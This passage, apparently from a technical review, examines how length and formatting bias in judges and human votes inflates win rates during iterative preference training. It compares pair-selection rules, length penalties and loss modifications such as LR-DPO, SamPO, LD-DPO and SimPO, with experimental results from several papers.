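Claude 3 Opus rose two places when only length was controlled for, and six when both length and formatting were. Correcting only for length can therefore miss much of the effect of style on an individual model, even though length is the strongest factor on average.

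These estimates come from ordinary votes, not from an experiment that varied style. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that explains its reasoning step by step, which may be both longer and more accurate. The regression would then attribute some of the gain in accuracy to style.

Arena-Hard offers a similar adjustment, applied to an LLM judge's verdicts instead of human votes. But the Arena-Hard results in the training papers discussed here are unadjusted win rates, so style may have influenced them.

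The site, now called Arena, cautions that the later extension of style control to emoji and sentiment has the same weakness, since positive answers may also be better ones. Arena still maintains style-controlled data for its text ranking. After andreferretti reported in *Text style control is out of sync* that a recent Gemini model was missing from the public dataset, a staff member added it by hand. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, the ranking code is open source, and Arena has logged every change to its methods since July 2025.

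### The Llama 4 Maverick case

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a high Chatbot Arena score for what it called an experimental chat version, which was different from the model it offered for download.

A post by the software blogger Simon Willison (2025) quotes Arena's response. Arena released the results of more than 2,000 head-to-head comparisons, announced that it would add the downloadable version to the ranking, and changed its policies. It described the experimental entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and wrote that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena's early analysis suggested that style and tone were an important factor in the votes.

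The case suggests that human votes aren't a neutral check on style, because a developer can optimize for voters' tastes as well as for a judge's. It isn't evidence of drift over rounds, since Arena didn't link the model's style to repeated training in its statement. Arena now lists only models that are generally available to the public.

### Tests that don't need a statistical correction

#### Comparing models at the same length

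If two models write equally long answers, length can't explain why one wins more often. Shen and colleagues used this idea to compare training losses. They tuned each loss separately, trained over several rounds and plotted the score against the growth in answer length. The plot shows the quality each method reaches at a given length. Comparing the methods this way gave their modified DPO loss a clearer advantage than comparing them round by round.

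Wu and colleagues' final DPO and SPPO models allow a similar comparison. Their answers were almost equally long, so average length can't explain why the SPPO model did better. It had higher win rates, scored 7.59 on MT-Bench against the DPO model's 7.09, and solved 42.7% of the GSM8K math problems against 32.3%.

Two models with the same average answer length can still differ greatly in length on individual prompts, and they can differ in formatting. Some developers instead split the prompts by whether the model's answer is longer or shorter than the baseline's, then average the win rates of the two groups. Dubois and colleagues found that this balanced win rate has a correlation of 0.95 with human rankings but becomes unstable when one group is small. Cutting GPT-4's bad answers short raised its balanced win rate by 40.8 points.

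#### Asking people

In the blind comparison by Yuan and colleagues, later versions of the self-rewarding model won by growing margins. Three of the researchers judged each pair of answers, and the majority decided. The results agreed with GPT-4's judgments on a larger set of 256 prompts.

This is useful support for a real improvement, but the test was small. With 50 comparisons, a model would have to win about 70% of the time to have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant preference. Having the same chance of detecting a 55% win rate would take about 780 comparisons. The blinding was also imperfect, because the final model's answers were more than twice as long as the first version's, and researchers who knew this could often have guessed the source. Independent readers and answer pairs of similar length would make the test stronger.

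#### Using tasks with checkable answers

Questions with known answers, such as math problems, can be scored for accuracy regardless of how the response is presented. If win rates rise and accuracy doesn't, the gain may come from presentation. In the self-rewarding run, the win rate doubled while accuracy fell from 35.5% to 31.9% on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and stayed at about 69% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

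This pattern seems to be common. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) found no correlation between LLM judges' preferences and results on a large collection of more concrete tests. This is compatible with AlpacaEval's close match to Chatbot Arena, because Arena measures which answers people prefer, and those may not be the accurate ones.

Checkable tasks can also miss real improvement, because they are a poor measure of whether an explanation is clear or a letter has the right tone. A fall in accuracy on these tasks doesn't prove style drift, since training on unrelated material can weaken a skill. Yuan and colleagues suggest that their training prompts had little to do with these tasks.

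#### Changing the judge

Training fits the policy to one judge's preferences, so high ratings from that judge are weak evidence of improvement. A different judge is a better check if it doesn't share the first one's biases. PairRM and GPT-4 Turbo both tend to favor longer answers in at least some settings, so their agreement doesn't rule out drift. Small tests with padded or reformatted answers can show in advance where two judges differ.

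All rounds need the same judge, because a model's win rate can change with the judge. When Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large judge the same five models, all three ranked them in the same order, but the older GPT-4's win rate ranged from 20.5% to 34.3%.

The choice of prompts also matters. SPPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 kept rising over three rounds on Llama-3-8B, but Chen and colleagues, who developed S-SPPO, measured scores of 31.0%, 30.1% and 29.8% on Arena-Hard. They call this a severe collapse, but a fall of 1.2 points over 500 prompts could easily be chance. Still, the clear gain on AlpacaEval's simpler prompts didn't carry over to Arena-Hard's harder ones.

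### Reading three rounds of iterative DPO

Wu and colleagues' DPO run on Mistral-7B shows how to use these tests together. The last row is the average accuracy on six benchmarks with fixed answers, including GSM8K.

| Measure | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate (%) | 14.7 | 20.4 | 24.5 | 23.4 |
| Length-controlled win rate (%) | 17.1 | 23.8 | 24.2 | 22.3 |
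| Length-controlled minus raw | +2.4 | +3.4 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.51 | 7.02 | 7.06 | 7.09 |
| GSM8K (%) | 41.9 | 40.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 |
| Six-test average (%) | 65.7 | 65.6 | 65.4 | 64.5 |

Correcting for length raised the model's win rate until round 1, while its answers were shorter than the baseline's. By round 3 its answers were longer, so the correction lowered the win rate.

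In round 1, the raw win rate rose by 5.7 points and the length-controlled win rate by 6.7, while answers grew by only 3%. This suggests that something other than length raised the win rates. It doesn't prove that the answers were more useful, because their formatting or tone may have influenced the judge, and the MT-Bench score fell by half a point.

In round 2, the raw win rate rose by 4.0 points and the length-controlled win rate by only 0.4, while answers grew 18% longer. Most of the raw gain probably came from the added length. The extra text isn't necessarily padding, though, because the length correction would also remove the benefit of useful additions.

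Both rates fall in round 3, but this decline is weak evidence on its own. With 805 prompts, each rate has a standard error of up to about 1.5 points, so a fall of 1.9 points in the length-controlled rate could be due to chance.

The 7.7-point drop on GSM8K is too large to be chance. The combined score on the other five tests rose slightly, so the drop isn't a sign of general decline. The model may have become worse at math, or it may have started presenting its solutions in a way that the automatic scoring handles badly. Someone would have to read a sample of the failed solutions to find out.

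PairRM, the judge used in training, ranked each new version above the one before. A team that relied on it alone would have chosen the model from round 3. An earlier model did better on the other measures, but they don't show whether round 1 or round 2 was better. To find out, independent readers could first compare answers from those two rounds that are similar in length and formatting, and then compare answers as the models normally write them. If round 2 won only the second comparison, its advantage would depend on length or formatting, and the readers could report whether the additional text had helped them.

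## How can training pairs be chosen so that length does not win?

Developers can counter a judge's length bias before training begins, when they pick the chosen and rejected answers. By then the policy has written its answers and the judge has scored them, so changing the selection rule takes almost no extra work. Developers have to apply the rule again in every round because each new policy writes different answers.

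### Letting length break near-ties

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* describes a rule that treats answers with similar scores as equally good and uses length to decide between them. The policy writes seven answers to each prompt, and the judge scores each one 11 times and averages the results. If $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest averages for the prompt, then

- the chosen answer is the shortest one that scores at least $(1-\rho)\,S_{\max} + \rho\,S_{\min}$
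- the rejected answer is the longest one that scores at most $(1-\rho)\,S_{\min} + \rho\,S_{\max}$

The parameter $\rho$, between 0 and 1, sets the width of both bands. Suppose that the seven answers have these scores and lengths, and that $\rho$ is 0.4:

| Answer | Score | Length (characters) | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.8 | 2,600 | Top (4.4 to 4.8) |
| B | 4.7 | 2,300 | Top |
| C | 4.5 | 1,700 | Top |
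| D | 4.3 | 2,000 | Neither |
| E | 4.1 | 2,200 | Bottom (3.8 to 4.2) |
| F | 4.0 | 1,500 | Bottom |
| G | 3.8 | 1,400 | Bottom |

Selection by score alone would pair A with G and teach the policy to prefer an answer 1,200 characters longer. The rule pairs C with E instead, so the chosen answer is 500 characters shorter than the rejected one. Other values of $\rho$ give other pairs:

| ρ | Chosen | Rejected | Length margin | Score gap |
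|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | G | +1,200 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | B | G | +900 | 0.9 |
| 0.4 | C | E | −500 | 0.4 |
| 1 | G | A | −1,200 | −1.0 |

As the last column shows, a wider band usually leaves a smaller difference in quality for the policy to learn from. When $\rho$ is below 0.5, the rule guarantees a score gap of at least $(1-2\rho)$ times the range of scores. Above 0.5 the bands overlap, and at 1 the shortest answer is always chosen and the longest rejected, whatever their scores.

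#### Results over four rounds

The experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After some preparatory training as a judge, the model gave answers averaging 1,943 characters. Over the next four rounds the averages were 1,949, 2,001, 2,064 and 2,003, so answers ended 3% longer than they started. The length-controlled win rate rose from 25.5% to 39.4%. On the harder Arena-Hard prompts, answers didn't get longer, and the score rose from 24.2% to 29.1%.

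The rule does not fully explain these steady lengths. The researchers also trained the same model with ordinary self-rewarding, in which the judge is not trained. They left $\rho$ at 0 for the first three rounds and used only a filter on very long answers in the first. Lengths still barely changed, at 1,983, 1,940 and 1,967 characters. Answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct also grew little under SPPO, so this base model is an easy test for any length control. The researchers also saved a copy of the model after each pass over the data and picked one to carry forward. In the last two rounds they picked the copy from the first or second of ten passes, which may also have limited growth.

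The clearest evidence for the rule comes from round 4, which they repeated with different settings.

| Run and setting in round 4 | Length (characters) | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-rewarding**, after round 3 | 1,967 | 34.6 | 34.9 |
| ρ = 0 | 2,063 | 36.1 | 34.7 |
| ρ = 0.1 | 2,005 | 35.4 | 35.5 |
| ρ = 0.3 | 1,806 | 32.0 | 35.8 |
| No pairs with a chosen answer over 2,500 characters | 1,982 | 33.3 | 32.9 |
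| **Meta-Rewarding**, after round 3 | 2,064 | 37.2 | 35.5 |
| ρ = 0 | 2,212 | – | – |
| ρ = 0.3 | 2,127 | – | – |
| ρ = 0.35 | 2,067 | – | – |
| ρ = 0.4 | 2,003 | 39.5 | 39.4 |

Without length control, one round lengthened the answers by 5% in one run and 7% in the other. Stronger control shortened them in both. In the self-rewarding run, going from no control to $\rho = 0.3$ lowered the raw win rate by 4.2 points and raised the length-controlled win rate by 1.2 points. The gain is small enough to be chance. The drop in raw win rate is probably not chance, but it may only be because the benchmark's judge scores long answers higher.

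The plain 2,500-character filter did worse. Its responses were about as long as those with $\rho = 0.1$, but its length-controlled win rate was 2.6 points lower, and the model finished below its round 3 level. A likely reason is that the filter removes whole pairs, so it discards a prompt that needs a long answer even when the rejected answer was longer still, whereas the band rule keeps the prompt and looks for a shorter good answer.

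The right value of $\rho$ depended on the run. At 0.3, answers became 8% shorter in the self-rewarding run and 3% longer in the Meta-Rewarding run. The right value also changed between rounds. For Meta-Rewarding, the researchers used 0 with the 2,500-character filter in round 1, then 0.32, 0.32 and 0.4 in rounds 2 to 4. Training the judge had pushed its scores toward the maximum, which may be why the later rounds needed wider bands. A developer who set $\rho$ in round 1 and never checked it again could lose control of length without noticing.

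### Charging for each character

Another approach subtracts a penalty from every answer's score and then picks the best and worst answers as usual:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,|y|$$

Here $|y|$ is the answer's length in characters and $\lambda$ is the penalty per character. For the seven answers above, with $\lambda = 0.0005$, C has the highest adjusted score (3.65) and E the lowest (3.00), so they form the pair, as they did with the bands. With $\lambda = 0.0003$, the pair is A and G, the same as with no penalty.

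#### A fixed price

*RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested a length penalty of 0.001 per character. This project produced the RLHFlow model that came to use so much bold. Dong and colleagues ran three rounds of iterative DPO on a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, once with their reward model alone and once with the penalty added. They also ran it with UltraRM-13B, an older reward model with a stronger length bias. The correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt averaged 0.06 for their own reward model and 0.19 for UltraRM.

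| Reward in training | Length on Arena-Hard | Length-controlled AlpacaEval (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their reward model | 656 | 31.3 | 29.1 | 80.7 |
| The same with the penalty | 382 | 38.1 | 22.1 | 78.8 |
| UltraRM-13B | 745 | 20.7 | 24.3 | 78.9 |

The penalty cut answer length by 42% and raised the length-controlled win rate by 6.8 points, but it lowered the Arena-Hard score by 7.0. Dong and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard, which had no length correction in this test, rewards verbosity. They point out that the UltraRM model beat the concise one there despite a much lower length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval. But Arena-Hard's queries are harder, and some may need the detail that the penalty removed. On tests with fixed answers, math accuracy fell by about two points, while scores on two programming tests rose by about the same amount.

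The penalty was probably larger than the length bias it was meant to correct, which would make the judge favor short answers. At 0.001 per character, an answer 1,000 characters longer than another needs one more point of reward to tie with it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a one-point lead corresponds to a 73% predicted chance that people prefer the longer answer. If rewards for one prompt have a standard deviation of 1 and lengths a standard deviation of 500 characters, a correlation of 0.06 between the two means that reward rises by only 0.00012 per character, about an eighth of the penalty.

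#### Searching for the price

DICE, a method from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, sets the price by measuring the training pairs. (This is a different team from the one behind S-SPPO.) It needs no separate judge, because a model trained with DPO can score answers with the log-ratio from the DPO loss. The adjusted reward is

$$r_{\mathrm{LR}}(x,y;\alpha) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \alpha\,|y|$$

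For any value of $\alpha$, the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 answers to each prompt form a pair. DICE looks for the value that makes the average length margin as close to zero as possible:

$$\alpha^{*} = \arg\min_{\alpha}\,\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,|y_w| - |y_l|\,\big]\Big|$$

The search takes little compute because each new value of $\alpha$ can be tried by reordering existing answers, without training a model.

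In the first round with Zephyr-7B, an open model that had already been through DPO, the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. At $\alpha = 0.023$ they were 21 characters shorter. The team then trained on pairs made with no penalty, with this penalty and with twice as much:

| α | Length (characters) | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
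| 0 | 2,570 | 15.4 | 13.3 |
| 0.023 | 2,109 | 19.3 | 18.9 |
| 0.046 | 876 | 9.1 | 14.4 |

Zephyr's length-controlled win rate before this training was 12.7%, so almost all of the gain depended on the penalty. Unlike in the Meta-Rewarding ablation, the raw win rate also rose. The length margin of 1,031 characters in the uncorrected pairs may have obscured most of the quality signal. Doubling the penalty cut answers to a third of their uncorrected length and lost most of the gain. The results were similar when half the training pairs came from an existing preference dataset, except that the raw win rate fell slightly with the penalty at 0.023. In this experiment, correcting the pairs also worked better than adding a length penalty to the DPO loss.

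Equal lengths in the training pairs don't guarantee that the policy's answers will stay the same length. Chen and colleagues also trained a Llama-3-8B model on balanced pairs for two rounds. Its raw win rate began 2.7 points below its length-controlled rate and ended 3.4 points above it. This suggests that its answers went from shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's to longer, though they may have needed to grow.

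The search can also show that a penalty is unnecessary. When the team replaced the log-ratio with an LLM judge that gave whole-number scores from 0 to 5, the best value of $\alpha$ was 0.

#### Putting scores and lengths on one scale

A price per character has no meaning until one knows the scale of the rewards. The 0.001 in one experiment and the 0.023 in the other can't be compared, and a new reward model needs a new price. *Thinking LLMs* (2024) deals with this by standardizing both quantities among the answers to each prompt:

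$$s \leftarrow N(s) - \rho\,N(\ell), \qquad N(z) = \frac{z - \mathrm{mean}(z)}{\mathrm{std}(z)}$$

This $\rho$ is a weight, not the width of a band. At 0.5, an answer that is two standard deviations longer than average for its prompt must score one standard deviation higher to offset the extra length. In the seven-answer example, a weight of 0.5 again selects C and E.

The paper compares models trained to write private notes before answering with models trained to answer directly. Without length control, the direct model's answers grew by around 15% in one round. The researchers set the length-control weight to the smallest value at which the chosen answers were, on average, no longer than the rejected ones. Like the search in DICE, this requires only the scored answers.

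With length control, the direct model's answers shortened from 2,878 to 2,787 characters in the first round. Answers from one version of the note-writing model also got slightly shorter, while those from another grew by 10%, from 1,300 to 1,431 characters. Training with the LLM judge Self-Taught Evaluator required a higher length-control weight than training with the reward model ArmoRM, although both judged answers from the same starting model.

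### Cleaning and length limits in developers' recipes

Meta trained Llama 3 in six rounds, each with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the developers noticed in the early rounds that their data, most of it written by models, contained too many emoji and exclamation points. They wrote rules to remove or edit such examples. They also limited the share of examples that contained overused phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I apologize".

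In later rounds, the latest model wrote 10 to 30 answers to each prompt for supervised fine-tuning, and a reward model kept the best. Before generating the answers, the developers added instructions about tone, style and formatting to the prompts, and varied them by type of task. This removes differences that the reward model could otherwise select for. If none of the answers has emoji, for example, the reward model can't favor answers that do.

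For DPO, Meta kept only pairs in which annotators had rated the chosen answer "better" or "significantly better", and discarded pairs with similar answers. This should reduce the number of pairs in which style alone decided the winner. Meta's report gives no before-and-after counts for any of these measures, so it shows what a large developer considered necessary but not how well it worked. Answers in the preference data were also longer than those for Llama 2, which Meta takes as a sign of more complex tasks, though drift could also have produced the increase.

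*Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a more recent recipe that limits length directly. The chat version, Olmo 3 Instruct, goes through one stage of DPO and then reinforcement learning, so its results concern a single round. The DPO data combine two kinds of pairs. In one, the chosen answer comes from a large model and the rejected answer from a small one. In the other, GPT-4.1 ranks answers from several models.

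Both kinds of pairs favored longer answers. In a fifth of the GPT-ranked pairs, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one, and in a fifth of the other pairs it was at least 564 tokens longer. The developers therefore removed pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens, but only from the general chat and multi-turn conversation data. They trained models with several cutoffs and chose among them by weighing benchmark scores against length and by trying out the models themselves.

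The limit made answers much shorter and lowered scores on math benchmarks. In informal tests, the developers almost always preferred the shorter model, and they accepted the lower scores. After reinforcement learning, however, the model that had started with shorter answers performed better, and its training was more stable. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the developers suspect this was because answers were limited to 8,000 tokens during reinforcement learning, and a concise model can fit more reasoning into that space.

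Limits on length differences have also been used in products. For Meta's social chat model, Nie and colleagues used a filter on length and emoji, which is one of the few controls here that cover more than length. A penalty per character has little effect on formatting because markup adds so few characters. Dong and colleagues don't report whether their concise model used less bold than the original.

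### When the longer answer deserved to win

The main objection to all these rules is that they can't distinguish padding from substance, which is also true of the length-controlled win rate. If answer A in the example was longer because it included a necessary detail that C omitted, the band rule trains the policy to omit that detail.

The rules differ in how easily that can happen. A per-character penalty lets a long answer win if its score is high enough. The band rule rejects a long answer whenever a shorter one falls inside the band, even if the long answer scores higher. The band is widest when the scores are most spread out, which is also when it does the most harm. If one answer is wrong and scores 1 while the best scores 5, $\rho = 0.4$ extends the top band down to 3.4, so the rule treats a mediocre answer as equal to an excellent one. A band with a fixed width, such as 0.3 points,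 would avoid this.

Olmo 3's 100-token limit removes pairs whose answers differ too much in length, whether the longer or the shorter answer won. The remaining pairs therefore contain no examples of when a much longer or much shorter answer is appropriate.

#### Evidence of a cost

Some evidence suggests that controlling length also removes length that answers need. Math scores in *Olmo 3* fell even though the limit applied only to chat data, which suggests that brevity learned in conversation carried over to problems that need written working. The lower Arena-Hard score under the fixed penalty also fits this explanation, but the benchmark's own bias could explain it too.

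*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) gives a more direct test for one-off DPO by splitting the UltraFeedback dataset into pairs in which the chosen answer was longer and pairs in which it was shorter. Training only on the pairs with shorter winners made the model collapse. Training on both groups gave a higher average score than training only on the pairs with longer winners. Discarding either group would therefore be a mistake.

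This supports balancing length, but it doesn't show that the average length margin should be zero. If better answers are longer on average, a zero margin over-corrects. Chen and colleagues justify their target by noting that length margins center near zero in UltraFeedback, which they consider a high-quality dataset. The study that split the dataset describes its chosen answers as usually the longer ones. Both can be true if the margin is small, but they support different conclusions about whether a good dataset should favor length at all.

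#### One setting for every prompt

An average length difference of zero between chosen and rejected answers can hide errors in opposite directions. Suppose half the prompts are simple questions, where the chosen answers are 600 characters longer because of padding. The other half ask for detailed instructions, where the chosen answers are 400 characters longer because they include more of the necessary steps. If a penalty lowers both differences by 500 characters, the average is zero. But the chosen answers to the simple questions are still 100 characters longer because of padding, and the more complete instructions now tend to be rejected.

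Standardizing length within each prompt helps only partly, because it adapts the penalty to the spread of lengths but not to whether the task calls for a long answer. It also exaggerates small differences. If all the answers to a prompt are within 20 characters of each other, those few characters matter as much as differences of 1,000 characters on other prompts. With a per-character penalty, they would have almost no effect, as they should.

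Using separate settings for different types of task is a practical compromise. The Olmo 3 developers partly did this when they exempted math and code from the limit. A team using DICE's search could likewise compute one $\alpha$ for factual questions and another for essays. The team would still have to choose a margin for each type, which it could do by asking independent readers to compare the answers that the control removed with the ones that replaced them.

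Length-Instruction Fine-Tuning (LIFT) uses instructions in the prompt, rather than a penalty, to control length. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), LIFT adds explicit length instructions to existing training prompts and then trains with DPO, so that the model learns to write at the requested length. Most prompts don't mention length, however, and for those the policy's default length still depends on which answers the judge prefers.

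## Can the training loss hold length steady?

The training loss can hold length steady, at least over three rounds. In the clearest experiment, a length term in the DPO loss kept answers near 2,000 characters, while plain iterative DPO lengthened them to about 5,600. Researchers have proposed many other losses that restrain length but have tested most of them in a single round.

A loss can act on two causes of length growth. The judge prefers long answers, and this preference shows up in the training pairs. DPO also sums changes in log-probability over tokens, which gives long answers larger totals. A loss that corrects only for this summing leaves the judge's preference in place.

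### A length term inside the loss

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the reinforcement-learning objective behind DPO and subtracted a penalty of $\alpha$ for every token in the answer. Repeating the derivation of DPO with this reduced reward gives length-regularized DPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)] + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

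The new term adds $\alpha$ times the length margin, so a longer chosen answer lowers the loss. Because the lengths of the answers in the dataset are fixed, the term only changes how much the policy has left to learn from each pair. When the chosen answer is longer, its length already explains part of the judge's verdict, so the policy moves less. If the chosen answer won despite being shorter, the policy has to move further to reach the same loss.

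The gradient weight, which sets how strongly a pair moves the policy, is $\sigma(-z)$, where $z$ is the value inside $\sigma$ in the loss. At the start of a round, the policy and reference model are identical, so only the length term remains. With $\alpha = 0.02$ the weights are:

| Length difference (tokens) | Weight if the chosen answer is longer | Weight if it is shorter | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
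| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 25 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 7.4 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 55 |

Ordinary DPO would give all these pairs a weight of 0.5. If every pair differed by 100 tokens, the two groups would balance when the longer answer won 88% of the time. If it won less often, training would initially push toward shorter answers.

The penalty works like the per-character deduction in pair selection, but it changes how much each pair counts rather than which answers form the pair. In the simplified model of repeated rounds, where the judge adds a bonus of $\lambda$ per unit of length, a penalty of $\alpha$ makes the length term $T(\lambda - \alpha)/\beta$ after $T$ rounds. A penalty equal to the bonus cancels it in every round, but one that is slightly too small or too large leaves an error that grows with each round.

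### Evidence from one round

Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on human preferences about dialogues and about summaries of Reddit posts. In the dialogues, the preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. Despite this small difference, ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. With the length term, answers were still slightly longer than before training, but much closer to the original lengths.

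A larger $\beta$ also shortens answers, because it keeps the policy closer to the reference model, but it restricts every kind of change, including useful ones. At the same average length, models with a small $\beta$ and a length penalty had win rates nearly 20% higher on dialogues, and nearly 15% higher on summaries, than models with a large $\beta$ and no penalty.

Park and colleagues also used each trained model's log-ratio as a reward and checked how it varied with length. On answers from the dataset, the reward had little or no correlation with length. On answers that the trained policies wrote themselves, length explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variation, even in models trained with the penalty. Methods such as DICE use the log-ratio to rank the policy's own answers, so a loss that restrains length in one round may still produce a length-biased reward for the next.

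### Three rounds with a length penalty

Liu and colleagues applied the same loss in every round after the first, with $\alpha$ set to 0.02, and called the method iterative length-regularized DPO (iLR-DPO). They left the penalty out of round 1 because their starting model wrote much shorter responses than the best models on AlpacaEval 2, which averaged about 2,000 characters.

| Stage | Length (characters) | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | GSM8K (%) |
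|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,376 | 12.4 | 17.7 | 72.0 |
| Round 1, no penalty | 2,058 | 30.5 | 29.4 | 73.7 |
| Round 2 | 1,938 | 41.7 | 42.1 | 66.4 |
| Round 3 | 2,045 | 50.3 | 50.5 | 65.8 |

Over the two rounds with the penalty, the length-controlled win rate rose by 21 points while average length hardly changed. Plain iterative DPO ended with a length-controlled win rate five points lower. It also scored below the penalized version's 7.02 on MT-Bench.

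The penalty did not stop the reward model, Starling-RM-34B, from favoring longer answers. When it picked the best of 64 answers from the final policy, its picks averaged 2,340 characters, 14% more than the policy's usual answers. Those picks had a length-controlled win rate of 61.6%, so many of them were probably better as well as longer. But a fourth round without the penalty could easily have made answers grow longer again.

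#### The costs

The drop on GSM8K's math problems came almost entirely in round 2, when the penalty began and the model started training on its own answers. Liu and colleagues report GSM8K only for the penalized version, so their results can't separate the effects of these two changes. Training on self-generated answers may be enough to cause the drop, since Wu and colleagues' unpenalized DPO run lost almost as much on GSM8K in its third round.

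Other evidence does suggest that the length penalty itself hurts performance. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a paper on the Ling models, reports that ordinary DPO worked better than length-regularized DPO, particularly on math and coding. It suggests that the regularization suppresses learning from answers that need to be long. The weights above show how this could happen. If a correct solution is 200 tokens longer than a wrong one because it includes the necessary steps, the pair starts with a weight of 0.02 and the policy learns almost nothing from it.

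Performance on hard prompts improved little. On Arena-Hard, iLR-DPO won 20.7% of comparisons, compared with 18.1% for plain iterative DPO and 22.1% for one-off DPO. With only 500 prompts, these differences could be chance, but any gain was much smaller than the one on AlpacaEval 2. Liu and colleagues note that length and verbosity are different things. They suggest replacing the length margin with a margin from a reward model trained to detect verbosity, which could avoid penalizing long answers that contain no padding.

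### Losses that count tokens differently

The length margin offsets the judge's preference directly. SamPO and LD-DPO instead change how the loss adds up tokens.

SamPO, from *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, compares equal numbers of tokens from the chosen and rejected answers. If the chosen answer has 400 tokens and the rejected one has 200, SamPO randomly picks 200 of the 400 and sums the log-ratios over those. In the earlier example where every token became 1% less likely, DPO's value inside $\sigma$ was −0.20 or +0.20, depending on which answer was longer, while SamPO's is zero in both cases.

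The researchers also tested an "iterative" version that replaces the reference model with the latest policy but reuses the same answers and labels. The results therefore show the effect of updating the reference model, not of generating new answers. Answers from Tulu 2 13B, an open model, averaged 262 tokens before training, 372 after DPO and 400 after iterative DPO. They averaged 339 after SamPO and 347 after iterative SamPO, and SamPO's length-controlled win rate was about three points higher than DPO's. Length was less stable in a small model trained on dialogues, where updating the reference model lengthened SamPO's answers from 113 to 138 tokens.

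LD-DPO, which Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed, keeps all the tokens but discounts the extra ones. (This is a different team from the one behind iLR-DPO.) If $l$ is the length of the shorter answer in a pair, the longer answer's log-probability becomes

$$\log \hat{\pi}(y \mid x) = \sum_{i \le l} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \alpha \sum_{i > l} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

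Here $\alpha$ discounts the tokens beyond the shared length. When it is 1, the loss is ordinary DPO, and when it is 0, those tokens have no effect. The best value was 0.5 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.3 for the Llama 2 13B chat model. Ignoring the extra tokens gave worse results, so they contained some useful information about quality.

The paper compares several losses after one pass over UltraFeedback. These are the AlpacaEval 2 results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

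| Loss | Length (tokens) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 326 | 38.3 |
| DPO | 393 | 40.2 |
| SimPO | 374 | 39.1 |
| SamPO | 368 | 40.8 |
| Length-regularized DPO | 318 | 41.1 |
| LD-DPO | 308 | 44.0 |

LD-DPO had the highest length-controlled win rate in all six model settings, and its answers were 8% to 39% shorter than DPO's. Its lead may be partly due to tuning, because the team tried ten discount values for LD-DPO but lists only one penalty value for length-regularized DPO.

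The LD-DPO paper attributes verbosity mainly to pairs in which the chosen answer is longer, but one of its experiments suggests that rejected answers matter just as much. Applying the discount only to chosen answers shortened the model's answers by 41 tokens, compared with 42 when it was applied only to rejected answers and 85 when it was applied to both. All the LD-DPO results come from a single round on existing answers, so they don't show whether the discount would still limit length if a judge kept rewarding longer answers.

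### SimPO in one round and in several

SimPO is a well-known loss in which length control seems to work in one round and fail over several. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replaced DPO's log-ratio with $m(y)$, the average log-probability per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[m(y_w) - m(y_l)] - \gamma\big)\Big], \qquad m(y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

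The constant $\gamma$ is the target margin between the chosen and rejected answers. The loss uses no reference model, which saves memory and computation.

Meng and colleagues conclude that dividing an answer's log-probability by its length prevents length exploitation. After one pass of SimPO, answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 1,825 characters, down from 1,899, while the length-controlled win rate rose from 26.0% to 44.7%. When they removed the division, a Mistral-7B model produced long, repetitive text and its length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. The rank correlation between an answer's average log-probability and its length was 0.82 without the division, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO.

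But when Shen and colleagues trained Mistral Nemo over several rounds on its own answers, the answers grew much longer with SimPO than with the other losses they compared, including DPO. SimPO's benchmark scores also rose quickly. Shen and colleagues conclude that length normalization alone doesn't suit training on self-generated answers.

Both results can be true. The claim that dividing by length prevents growth in length rests on comparing SimPO with and without the division, and the version without it has neither a reference model nor any other adjustment for length. DPO is a harder comparison because subtracting the reference model's log-probability already offsets part of the length effect. Meng and colleagues note that DPO's answers were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter.

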